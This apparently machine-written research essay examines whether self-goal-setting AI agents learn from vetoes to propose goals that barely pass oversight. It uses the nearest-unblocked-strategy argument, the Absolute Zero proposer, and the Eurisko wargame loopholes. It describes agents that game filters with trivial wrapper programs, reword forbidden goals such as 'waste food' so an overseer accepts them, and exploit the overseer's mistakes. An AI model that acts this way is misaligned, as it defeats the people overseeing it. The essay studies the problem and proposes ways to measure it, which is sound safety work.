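# Nearest unblocked strategies in agents that learn from vetoed goals

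## How goal-setting agents work and where a veto enters

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) generates its own goals and learns to achieve them. In most reinforcement learning, an engineer chooses a task and a program improves at it by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. An autotelic agent instead proposes something to try, tries it, scores the attempt, and uses the result to choose what to propose next. Researchers hope such agents will lead to open-ended learning, in which a robot or language model keeps acquiring skills after its designers have run out of tasks to give it.

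An autotelic agent, a program that picks its own goals, will sometimes pick bad ones. The obvious remedy is a veto, in which a person or an automatic check reviews each goal before the agent pursues it and refuses some. But the part of the agent that proposes goals, called the goal generator or proposer, usually learns too. It may learn from vetoes to stay far from what the overseer dislikes, or to propose goals that barely pass. The worry about goals that barely pass comes from the nearest unblocked strategy argument, an older argument in AI safety that an optimizer barred from one behavior moves to the closest behavior still allowed. No published experiment appears to test this directly on autotelic agents. Most of the evidence comes from related systems such as prompt optimizers and coding agents, and how well it applies to autotelic agents depends on how they work and where the veto is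 applied.

### The loop

The standard account comes from a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which defines a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal (a set of coordinates, an image, a sentence) and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. "Put the red apple in the fridge" becomes a goal for the agent only once the agent can also tell whether the apple is in the fridge.

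In each round of the loop, the agent first observes its situation. The goal generator then draws a goal, and the policy, which picks actions given a goal, acts for a while. The agent stores what happened and then relabels the attempt. For example, if the apple ended up on the counter, the agent can learn from the same sequence of actions as a success at "put the red apple on the counter". It scores the stored attempts with $R_g$ and updates the policy. Finally, it updates its goal descriptions, its scoring function and the goal generator.

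Vetoes are a problem worth studying because of that final update. Colas and colleagues call any architecture that selects its own goals autotelic, and in the simplest ones an engineer fixes the space of goals and the scoring functions in advance. A generator that always drew at random from a fixed list would keep running into the same vetoes at the same rate. A generator's proposals can shift only if its parameters or the information it reads change.

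The goals a generator learns to prefer depend on what its design rewards. Some designs reward novelty, which steers proposals towards parts of the goal space that the agent has rarely visited. Others reward intermediate difficulty. A third signal is learning progress, the recent change in the agent's competence at a goal or a group of similar goals. An agent whose success at slicing potatoes has gone from 20% to 50% is making progress, while one that stays at 95% or at zero is not. Many systems use the absolute value of the change, so that the agent also practises skills it is losing. Learning progress avoids a problem that Colas and colleagues point out in measures of difficulty. A goal that depends on a coin flip always has a success rate of 50%, so it looks ideally difficult even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

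Agents of this kind choose their own goals, but an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress, as *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes in its review of the field. That signal does not depend on whether a goal is permitted. A veto adds a second pressure on the agent, which does.

### Goals in plain language

Early autotelic agents mostly had goals such as target positions in a maze, which nobody would need to veto. Goals expressed in language can include ones that someone would. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, an agent that acts in a text-based kitchen with a fridge, a knife, a trash can and some ingredients. A language model (a 2023 version of ChatGPT) fills three roles. The goal generator reads the agent's previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then writes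 a new goal and breaks it into two to four steps. The relabeler lists up to ten things the agent achieved in an episode, whatever the agent was trying to do. The reward function judges whether the agent reached a given goal.

For the first 4,000 episodes, LMA3 practices only goals that the relabeler has already described. After that, the goal generator takes over. In 10,000 episodes, the agent collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. Most were harmless, such as "slice a yellow potato", but others included "wield the knife", "waste food" and "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher". An overseer who forbids wasting food would find it easier to rule on "waste food" than on the dishwasher goal.

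The language model that generates LMA3's goals is not trained during this process, so a veto could not work by adjusting its training. Only the model's input changes, as the list of reached goals grows.

### A proposer that learns from rejection

Absolute Zero Reasoner does have such a generator. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model in two roles. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, the model has to work out the output, the input, or (from several input-output pairs) the program. No human writes the tasks. They are puzzles and not goals in a world, but each one serves as a goal in the loop above. The model proposes it, attempts it, gets a score, and learns in both roles.

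A proposed program must pass three checks before it reaches the solver. It has to run without error and return something. It must not use any of 15 restricted modules and calls, including `subprocess`, `threading`, `random` and `os.environ`. These restrictions are meant partly to protect the machine that runs the code. The program also has to be deterministic, which the system tests by running it twice and comparing the outputs.

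A proposal that passes earns what Zhao and colleagues call a learnability reward. The solver tries the task eight times. If $\bar{r}$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer gets

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver rarely gets right. A task that the solver gets right four times in eight earns 0.5, and one that it gets right once in eight earns 0.875, the maximum. A slightly harder task that the solver never gets right earns nothing. This proposer therefore already has a reason to work right next to a boundary, though the boundary is one of difficulty, not of permission. The design is still in use, and *CompassPlay* (2026) describes one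 minus the solve rate as a common reward for proposers.

Zhao and colleagues count a proposal that fails validation as a formatting error, so it scores −1. The score is the same whether the program crashed, imported `subprocess` or gave different answers on two runs, so it doesn't show which rule the proposal broke. The proposer's prompt, however, lists the restricted packages and forbids them "in any form, even in comments".

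Valid tasks go into a store, whatever reward they earned, but rejected programs do not. When the proposer writes its next program, it usually receives six tasks drawn at random from the store and an instruction to write something different. Zhao and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, which many training set-ups use to keep a model close to its starting behavior, so the proposals were freer to change over 500 training steps.

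Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the proposed programs moved towards the forbidden ones. They logged the programs' complexity and diversity, and both rose. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) later sampled 800 proposed questions from different points in training and found that the questions got harder and the model's outputs became less varied at the level of individual tokens. These measures of difficulty and variety don't show whether programs came closer to using `subprocess`, since a program can become harder or stranger without doing so.

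One abandoned side experiment is more relevant to the question. To get harder tasks, Zhao and colleagues asked the proposer to build new programs on top of its old ones and filtered out any program that didn't include them. The model often responded with a program that just called the old one and returned its answer, which passed the filter but made the task no harder. They don't report a count, and the filter differs from a veto because it required something rather than prohibiting it. Still, the trained proposer found a way to satisfy the filter without serving its purpose.

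### Three ways for a veto to reach the generator

A filter-only veto discards the goal and leaves the goal generator unchanged. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, give good reason to treat this kind of veto separately. In a loop modeled on Absolute Zero Reasoner, they separated the gate that admits or discards a proposed task from the reward that updates the model. With the gate on, learning was stable with every version of the reward they tried, and accuracy on the coding task rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71. With the gate off, accuracy fell to nearly zero with every version. Their gate only tested whether a program ran and gave a consistent answer, so the result does not bear on drift towards forbidden goals. But discarding a proposal and penalizing it are different interventions, and an experiment on vetoes should vary them separately.

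Vetoes that only filter goals are rarer than they look. In both of these systems, the proposer and the solver are the same model under two prompts, so training the solver on accepted tasks also changes the model that writes the next proposals. Absolute Zero Reasoner also puts accepted tasks in the proposer's prompt as examples. To keep vetoes from influencing later proposals, the proposer would need its own frozen weights and a prompt that does not depend on earlier decisions. Zhao and colleagues partly separated the two roles in one comparison by training only the solver and leaving out the proposer's reward, and the average benchmark score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Judging by this one result, from a model with seven billion parameters, a developer worried about what a proposer learns from rejection could stop rewarding it with only a small loss in performance.

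A penalized veto lowers the goal generator's training reward, as the −1 in Absolute Zero Reasoner does. *G-Zero* (2026) describes another −1, for proposals with missing parts, and a separate penalty for proposals that resemble others in the same batch. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a task that fails its validity check is dropped from the solver's training, and the proposer receives zero. A zero can also act as a penalty, because training methods of this family usually compare each reward with an average. If four proposals earn 0.875, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is about 0.47, and the update makes the proposal that earned zero less likely. These systems mostly penalize malformed, repetitive or uncheckable tasks, but a penalty for a harmful goal would be applied at the same point in the calculation.

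A shown veto is a veto recorded in the text that the goal generator reads before its next proposal. Because LMA3's language model is fixed, this would be the direct way for a veto to influence its goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that sets its own tasks but also takes in a user's feedback and keeps a long-term memory. A note that the user refused a certain goal could go in the feedback or the memory and, unlike a score of −1, could include the reason. The list of restricted packages in Absolute Zero Reasoner's prompt is not a shown veto, because it states a rule in advance and does not record a particular refusal.

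A system can use more than one of these at once, and they may well push later proposals in different directions.

### What drift is and how to count it

The permitted set is all the goals that the overseer's rule would let through in practice, which can differ from what the rule states. Absolute Zero Reasoner requires programs to be deterministic, but it checks this by running each program twice and comparing the outputs. A program that gives a different answer once in a thousand runs will pass about 998 times in 1,000. Language-model overseers make mistakes too. When Colas and colleagues compared LMA3's reward function with human labels on 100 episodes, they estimated that it accepted 9% of failures as successes. A language model that judged permission with the same error rate would let through about one forbidden goal in eleven.

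The edge consists of the permitted goals most similar to forbidden ones, such as putting the potatoes in the dishwasher. Drift is a rise in the share of accepted proposals that lie near the edge, compared with the same agent trained without vetoes.

The veto rate can be an incomplete measure, although it is easy to collect in any system with a veto. As a hypothetical example, suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 proposals early in training and another 1,000 later.

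| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Vetoed | 200 | 20 |
| Accepted | 800 | 980 |
| Accepted and near the edge | 80 | 245 |
| Share of accepted near the edge | 10% | 25% |

The veto rate has dropped from 20% to 2%, while the number of near-edge goals the agent pursues has tripled. Per thousand proposals, there are 180 fewer vetoes, 165 more accepted goals near the edge, and 15 more accepted goals elsewhere. Most of the improvement could therefore consist of proposals that moved just far enough to pass, though the veto rate alone would suggest that the agent had learned the rules. If the overseer would refuse one in twenty near-edge goals on a closer look, the agent now pursues about 12 such goals per thousand proposals, up from 4.

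The same fall in vetoes could come from an agent that had learned what the overseer cares about. That agent might have 98 of its 980 accepted goals near the edge, which is still 10%. The veto rate would be 2% for both agents, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Pu and colleagues found something similar with a different measure. When they let 40% of invalid programs through the gate, accuracy on the task they were training collapsed to 0.004, while a broader average over several tasks stayed slightly above its starting value.

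Even the rise from 10% to 25% does not establish drift by itself. An agent that seeks novelty or learning progress uses up its easy goals and moves on to odder ones, and some of those will lie near the edge whether or not anyone vetoes anything. Hence the comparison with a twin trained without vetoes. The experimenter applies the overseer's rule to the twin's proposals on paper only, sets aside those it would have refused, and counts the near-edge share of the rest. If $e_v$ is that share for the agent with vetoes and $e_0$ for its twin, then

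$$\text{drift} = (e_v^{\text{late}} - e_v^{\text{early}}) - (e_0^{\text{late}} - e_0^{\text{early}}).$$

If the twin had stayed at 10%, drift in the example would be 15 percentage points. If the twin's own curiosity had taken it from 10% to 22%, drift would be 3 points, and the vetoes would explain little of the change.

The hardest part is deciding what "near" means. Colas and colleagues measured how novel LMA3's goals were by using a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then taking the distance to the closest other goal. The same calculation could measure how far a new goal is from the nearest forbidden one. But it would capture similarity of wording better than similarity of consequences, and it might not put the dishwasher goal near "waste food". For programs, Zhao and colleagues already computed how many edits separate the structure of a new program from that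 of the examples in its prompt. Applying that measure to rejected programs would take little more than keeping them. Whichever measure an experimenter picks, they have to fix the cutoff for "near" before training starts, since a cutoff chosen afterwards could make drift appear or vanish.

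## The view that vetoes push proposals to the nearest allowed goal

The simplest reason to expect drift is that a veto removes an option but not what made it attractive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made this argument about penalties on an AI's behavior in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website that covered AI alignment. If an optimizer ranks some behavior X highest and its programmers add a penalty that covers X, the new top-ranked behavior may be the one most similar to X that the penalty doesn't cover.

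### The happiness example

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers make it more capable, and it realizes that heroin would make people happy. They notice the plan in time and add a penalty of 100 utility points for giving humans heroin. A slightly smarter AI plans to use cocaine instead. The programmers penalize the other prohibited drugs, and the AI considers inventing a drug they haven't listed. They then extend the penalty to the AI forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug. The AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. The AI keeps getting smarter until the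 programmers can no longer edit it, and then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

On round $i$, the AI has a utility function $U_i$, and its best attainable option is $X_i$. The programmers dislike $X_i$ and add a penalty term $P_i$, which gives a new function $U_{i+1}$. The best option under $U_{i+1}$ looks acceptable until the AI can conceive of more options. Its new best option, $X_{i+1}$, then differs from $X_i$ by about as little as it takes to escape $P_i$.

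The problem therefore comes from combining patches with a growing set of options. An autotelic agent's options grow by design, since the loop is meant to acquire skills and move on to goals that need them. If the overseer has nothing to veto for a while after a round of vetoes, the agent may have learned the rule, or it may just not have learned how to do the next thing the overseer would refuse.

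The programmers in the story catch every plan but the last before the AI carries it out. An overseer with a veto also tries to catch bad plans before they are carried out. Yudkowsky grants that the story might end safely if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely and hid nothing from them, though he would not want to rely on that. A veto over every goal is an attempt at this arrangement. For an autotelic agent, the argument therefore implies a milder outcome than the catastrophe in the story. The agent would keep proposing goals just outside those already refused, and the overseer would mistakenly approve some of them.

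Yudkowsky also says that when lawmakers ban a profitable practice, businesses often switch to the closest legal one. *"Spice"-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* (Groth, Roider and colleagues, 2023) documents a case involving German drug law. After several countries restricted JWH-018, one of the first synthetic cannabinoids sold as "Spice", producers altered the molecule slightly, and at least eight similar substances reached the German market within about three years. In November 2016 Germany banned whole chemical groups. The ban did not cover molecules with a three-ring core, and a new generation of these arrived two weeks after it took effect. In June 2018, a month before Germany added one of these drugs to its narcotics list, a related molecule containing fluorine replaced it in the Munich autopsies. The forensic team had rated the earlier drug a minor factor in five of its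 six cases, but rated its replacement a possible contributor to death in most cases.

The group-wide bans did help. Significantly fewer new drugs appeared each year, and the Munich team found these drugs in significantly fewer autopsies. A broad patch seems to leave fewer close substitutes than a narrow one, even if it leaves some. It is uncertain how far this applies to a goal generator, because many competing producers who can read the law are a poor model of a single program that may see only refusals.

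### Does a goal generator meet the preconditions?

Yudkowsky expects the pattern only under three conditions. The agent must keep searching by the same criterion after someone vetoes a proposal, so that similar proposals still score well. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all those similar proposals. And the programmers must lack a complete specification of what they value.

Most goal generators satisfy the first condition, since novelty, difficulty and learning progress do not depend on permission. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that chooses goals by predicted learning progress. A network estimates the agent's chance of success at each goal, and the agent compares this estimate with one from an older copy of the network. The agent picks some goals at random, a share that falls from all to a fifth during training, and draws the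 rest in proportion to the absolute difference between the two estimates. The network takes each goal as text, so training it on one goal also shifts its estimates for goals with similar meanings. If the agent is improving quickly at a goal that the overseer then forbids, it will probably predict progress on similar goals too.

But choosing goals in proportion to their estimated progress weakens the effect. Suppose the forbidden goal has an estimated progress of 0.4, its closest permitted neighbor has 0.3, and ten unrelated goals have 0.03 each. Ignoring the random choices, the agent picks the neighbor 30% of the time. If a filter discards the forbidden goal and the agent draws again, it picks the neighbor 50% of the time. An agent that always took the highest score would go from never choosing the neighbor to always choosing it.

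Even the rise to 50% is not drift, because the permitted proposals of a twin trained without vetoes would show the same 50%. Drift requires the vetoes to change the scores themselves, and Yudkowsky's argument alone gives no reason to expect that from a filter-only veto. A penalized veto is closer to the case he describes, because the −1 in Absolute Zero Reasoner changes the proposer's reward in the same way that $P_i$ changes $U_i$.

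The second condition depends on the goal space. Tic-tac-toe is Yudkowsky's example of a domain that is not rich, because someone who wants to forbid the center square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. An overseer could do the same for a robot whose goals are positions on a small grid. By contrast, LMA3 generated about 9,000 distinct goals in a toy kitchen, and Absolute Zero Reasoner can propose any short Python program that passes its checks. Python has more than one way to start another process or produce a random number, and a list of 15 restricted names would have to cover all of them.

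Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with chess. The game is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but its rules define a win exactly, so a programmer who makes winning the aim does not face an endless series of patches. Most of what overseers care about has no such definition. People have a single word for "poisonous", but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, and "wasteful" is no simpler. Yudkowsky concludes that labeled examples are unlikely to mark out such a shape. Vetoes are labeled examples, so anyone who thinks an agent can learn the general rule behind them has to reject this conclusion.

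The third condition affects whether drift does harm more than whether drift happens. If the overseer's rule matched the overseer's values perfectly, goals at the edge of what the rule allows would be as acceptable as any other allowed goals, and an agent that crowded there would do no damage. A chess engine, for example, does nothing wrong by making legal moves that are one square away from illegal ones. The gap between rule and values is probably smaller with a human overseer than with a written penalty, because a person can refuse a goal without defining what is wrong with it. But that person usually judges a short description of the goal, before seeing what the agent will do to achieve it.

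Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented below the Arbital entry that he largely agreed with the reasoning but did not expect the problem to arise. A system that maximizes something minus ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed" to him, so he expected reasonable developers to build something else. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents would maximize anything over a rich space. He thought such agents would, including the designs Christiano favored, in which an agent acts on human approval. Part of this dispute is settled for autotelic agents, because Zhao and colleagues trained a proposer to maximize a learnability score with a fixed penalty for breaking a list of rules, the kind of design Christiano thought sensible people would avoid. But the penalty was meant to keep tasks valid and the machine safe, and nobody presented it as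 a way to give the model good values. Yudkowsky himself preferred a different approach to overseeing goals, which was to confine an AI to approved categories of action.

### What a cost budget implies

A theorem about constrained reinforcement learning looks at first like a proof that optimizers go to the edge. In the setting that Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study, an agent earns rewards and incurs costs, and its expected total cost must stay within a budget $d$. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected cost, both discounted over time, the problem is

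$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Fan and colleagues assume that some policy stays within the budget, but every policy that would be best without the budget exceeds it. They prove that every best policy within the budget then uses all of it, so $J_c(\pi) = d$.

The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. If two policies have certain frequencies, some third policy has any weighted average of them. Now suppose that a best policy within the budget, $\pi^*$, left part of the budget unspent. Let $\pi_r$ be a best policy without a budget. It must earn strictly more than $\pi^*$, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would be a best unrestricted policy that fits the budget, and by assumption there is none. Mix the two, with weight $\lambda$ on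 $\pi_r$. The mixture earns

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_r(\pi^*) + \lambda\, J_r(\pi_r) > J_r(\pi^*),$$

and it stays within the budget as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r) - J_c(\pi^*)}.$$

The right-hand side is positive, so a suitable mixture exists. It beats $\pi^*$, which was supposed to be best, and that is a contradiction.

For example, with a budget of 10, a cautious policy that uses 6 and earns 50 can be mixed with a reckless one that uses 26 and earns 90. The weight on the reckless policy can be at most (10 − 6)/(26 − 6), or 0.2. At that weight, the mixture uses exactly 10 and earns 58.

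The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can choose any stationary policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state). Fan and colleagues note that it extends to a neural network only if the network can reach the same optimum. The theorem establishes where the optimum lies, but not whether training gets there.

The larger obstacle is that a veto amounts to a budget of zero, if each forbidden goal costs 1 and each permitted goal costs 0. Every agent that obeys the overseer then spends its whole budget, whether its goals are close to the forbidden ones or far from them. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't distinguish one permitted goal from another. Its proof adds a little of the reckless policy, which a veto rules out. The theorem would apply more directly if a designer let an agent pursue some questionable goals but capped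 their average rate at, say, 5%. If the agent would gain from exceeding the cap, its best policy would have a rate of exactly 5%.

If the best option is forbidden, we can infer that the best permitted option is similar to it only by assuming that similar goals have similar scores. Suppose a forbidden goal scores 10, its nearest permitted neighbor scores 2, and an unrelated permitted goal scores 8. An agent barred from the first goal should choose the unrelated one. The assumption often seems to hold in numerical optimization, where quantities can change gradually up to a limit. Schoenauer and Michalewicz, two researchers in evolutionary computation, built search methods on the observation that the best solution to a constrained problem very often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow. Similar goals in plain language can have very different scores, since changing a single word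 can make a goal useless or dangerous.

### New loopholes far from the old ones

A wargame tournament from the early 1980s is a well-known example of patches that led to new loopholes. In *Nature of Heuristics III* (1983), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat describes entering fleets designed with Eurisko, a program that generated designs, tested them in simulation and turned the results into rules of thumb. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on futuristic warships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. After many nights of simulated battles, it arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons.

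The fleet exploited the rulebook. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Another ship was so small and agile that normal enemy ships couldn't hit it. In a losing battle, Eurisko's side could leave that ship alone at the front, repair the rest behind it and start again. The fleet won the 1981 tournament.

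The organizers responded by prohibiting repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Lenat describes two other rule changes in a companion article. One slowed a maneuver in which damaged warships traded places with fuel ships at the rear, and the other banned fighters that carried their own launching equipment and so needed no carrier. By Lenat's account, the new rules introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One loophole led to a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Eurisko's new fleet won in 1982 as well.

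All of Yudkowsky's preconditions were present. Eurisko still searched for fleets that would win, the number of legal fleets was immense, and nobody had fully defined a realistic one. New loopholes did appear, but they were not especially near the old ones. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armor, almost the reverse of the year before. Both fleets lacked large weapons and followed a general heuristic of choosing almost the most extreme value for each design setting. An overseer who looked only for fleets similar to the banned one would have missed the second winner.

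The size of the steps a search can take may therefore matter as much as where the best option lies. Eurisko could produce a complete redesign when the rules changed, but a goal generator that training alters in small steps may reach a nearby goal more easily than a distant one that scores higher. Eurisko's win also involved a good deal of human judgment. Lenat reviewed the runs about every twelve hours, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%.

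### Why goals near a veto can stay novel

Autotelic agents may also favor goals near vetoed ones because those goals score as more novel, a possibility Yudkowsky's argument does not cover. An agent never practices a vetoed goal, so the goal never enters the record of what the agent has done and continues to count as new. The permitted goals beside it also count as newer than they would if the agent had been free to go past them. This is an inference from how novelty scores work, and no published experiment appears to have tested it with vetoes.

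Novelty search, a method from evolutionary robotics, shows how this would work. As Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, define it, the novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ closest neighbors among past and current candidates:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, v_i),$$

where the distance compares what the candidates do, and not how they work inside.

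Suppose goals are points on a line that starts at 1, the agent has practiced goals 1 to 6, and $k$ is 2. The overseer vetoes everything above 7. Goal 7 is one step from 6 and two from 5, so its novelty score is the average, 1.5. Goal 3.5 lies halfway between two practiced goals and scores 0.5. Goal 7, at the edge of the permitted range, is the most novel permitted goal. An otherwise identical agent without vetoes could practice goal 8, after which goal 7 would score only 1, so the veto makes goal 7's score 50% higher than it would otherwise have been.

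When goals lie on a line, this pull doesn't last. Once the agent has practiced goal 7, repeating it scores 0.5, the same as any other goal from 1 to 7. In a space with more features, the agent takes longer to practice every goal on the edge. If goals have two features that each run from 1 to 100, and the overseer forbids everything above 50 on the first, the edge is a row of 100 goals. With a third feature it has 10,000. But the rest of the permitted set grows just as fast, so the edge is 2% of it in both cases. The pull would last longer in the larger space, but the agent would also have many equally new goals elsewhere. Drift from this cause should be clearest when the agent has explored most of the interior and little of the edge.

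Experiments on bounded spaces suggest that the pull toward the edge would weaken with time. Doncieux and colleagues ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on a mathematical toy problem, a simulated maze and a robot arm that pushes a ball. After reaching the limits of what was possible, the search re-explored the interior, where some areas had become relatively novel again. A veto has the same effect on the agent's record as a wall, because the agent practices nothing beyond either. But when they rewarded distance from the whole region explored so far, the population moved to the borders and tended to stay there. How long an agent stays at the edge may therefore depend on how its designer defines novelty.

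Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argued in *Novelty search* that the method behaves like a uniform random search in the long run. If that also held inside a permitted set, 2% of accepted goals in the example above would end up at the edge. So would 2% of the twin's permitted proposals, and drift would return to zero.

A small pull towards the edge might remain even then, because a goal there has practiced neighbors on only one side. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013) note in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* that distance measures favor some regions over others, particularly at the border of what is feasible. Their system draws spaceships for video games under constraints such as a minimum size. It measures the novelty of each valid ship only against other valid ships, so rejected designs are missing from the comparison, just as vetoed goals would be. It also keeps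 a separate population of invalid ships and breeds from those closest to being valid. A goal generator that learned how close each vetoed goal came to being allowed would be pushed towards the edge in a similar way.

A designer could remove much of the effect by recording refused goals as if the agent had practiced them. If the agent on the line proposed goal 8 and the system refused it but stored it as a past goal, goal 7 would score 1, as it does for the twin.

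Agents driven by learning progress would behave differently. If the agent tracks progress separately for each goal, a goal it has never practiced shows no progress, so the agent would propose it only by random choice. In the system that Gaven and colleagues built, practicing one goal also changes the estimated progress on similar goals. As that agent improved at permitted goals similar to the forbidden ones, its estimated progress on the forbidden goals could rise too, and it might propose them again.

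## The view that an agent can learn what its vetoes have in common

A patch that blocks one behavior still allows similar ones. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an AI should treat its patches as examples and work out the general restriction behind them. If a goal generator could do this with vetoes, it would stop proposing goals similar to a vetoed one, and the overseer would not have to refuse each of them.

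Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a patch against breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase, then a red one, and the designers keep adding patches, eventually including one for black vases with enamel decoration. A robot that looked for what the patches had in common would soon conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong notes that even the first patch requires some generalization, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and any light.

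Armstrong's harder case mixes unrelated patches: don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, don't obey a drunk person's orders. He hoped that an AI could infer from such a list a rule as different as "don't imprison small children". He left open whether any list would be rich enough, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate people instead. He later commented that the post was old and that he no longer really agreed with it.

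### The simplest rule that fits

One commenter on the post was optimistic because of how neural networks learn to recognize images. A network that memorizes examples is usually more complex than one that generalizes, and training has to change its parameters more. Networks therefore tend to find a fairly simple, smooth fit first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. The commenter added that if predicted costs vary smoothly, actions that closely resemble a very costly one will be predicted to be costly too. An agent that is unsure of its reward would then avoid those similar actions as well.

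This effect counteracts the one described in the last section, where practicing one goal raised the estimated progress on similar goals. Suppose, as before, that the closest permitted neighbor of a forbidden goal has an estimated progress of 0.3 and unrelated goals have 0.03. Suppose also that the agent subtracts a predicted veto penalty, which is 1 for the forbidden goal. If 10% of that penalty carries over to the neighbor, the neighbor still scores 0.2 and remains the most attractive permitted goal. If 30% carries over, it scores zero and the agent prefers the unrelated goals. Whether vetoes steer the agent away from goals similar to the forbidden one therefore depends on how far the penalty spreads compared with how far the estimated progress spreads.

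Another commenter pointed out that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from button presses" may be the simplest rule that fits the data, and an AI that learned this rule would try to get the button pressed. The equivalent rule for vetoes is "a goal is forbidden if the overseer refuses it", which fits every veto by definition. A generator that learned this rule could look for wordings that the overseer would accept. For example, LMA3, the kitchen agent, might describe wasting food as "clear out the fridge".

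Something similar can happen without any manipulation. Suppose an overseer vetoes all wasteful goals except those that mention the dishwasher, because the waste in those is hard to spot. The most accurate prediction of the overseer's vetoes then includes an exception for dishwashers. An agent that learns exactly which goals are permitted also learns the overseer's mistakes, and can use them to find goals the overseer should veto but won't.

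A third commenter replied that the danger depends on what the AI is trying to do. An AI confident that its aim is human happiness would evaluate any change to its concept of happiness using the concept it already has, and would see no gain in making happiness easier to satisfy. By the same reasoning, an agent trying to do what its overseer wants would gain nothing from a misleading description. But the goal generators described so far pursue novelty, difficulty or learning progress, and treat a veto only as an obstacle. Armstrong's proposal seems to also need a model of what the overseer wants that affects which goals the generator prefers.

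### What three vetoes are evidence for

Suppose a room holds 50 vases, ten of them white, and the overseer has vetoed three goals that would each break a white vase. The vetoes fit both a narrow rule against breaking white vases and a broad rule against breaking any vase. The agent can compare the two rules using Bayes' rule, multiplying their prior odds by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each rule. That ratio depends on how the three examples were chosen.

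If the examples are random draws from the forbidden class, the narrow rule does much better. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, give the standard formula. For a rule $h$ that covers $|h|$ items, the probability of $n$ particular examples, all of which fit the rule, is

$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}.$$

This is $1/10^3$ for the narrow rule and $1/50^3$ for the broad one, so the vetoes favor the narrow rule by $5^3$, or 125 to 1. (If the same vase can't come up twice, the ratio is about 163 to 1.) If the overseer forbade breaking any vase, it would be a suspicious coincidence for three random examples all to be white.

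An autotelic agent usually gets its vetoes differently, because it chooses the goals and the overseer only responds to them. If the agent proposed breaking three white vases, an overseer following either rule would have refused all three. The ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and the vetoes should not change the agent's prior. An agent that initially thought the broad rule four times as likely should still think so. If it wrongly treated its vetoes as random draws, it would favor the narrow rule by about 31 to 1 and might then propose breaking a blue vase. A mistake about how the examples were chosen could therefore produce the colored-vase sequence in an agent that otherwise reasons correctly.

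In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, the psychologists Navarro, Dry and Lee call the first assumption strong sampling and the second weak sampling. They also consider learners who think that each example has a probability $\theta$ of being a random draw from the class and otherwise carries no information about its size. If there are $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible items, an example that fits the rule has probability

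$$P(x \mid h, \theta) = (1-\theta)\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} + \theta\frac{1}{|h|}.$$

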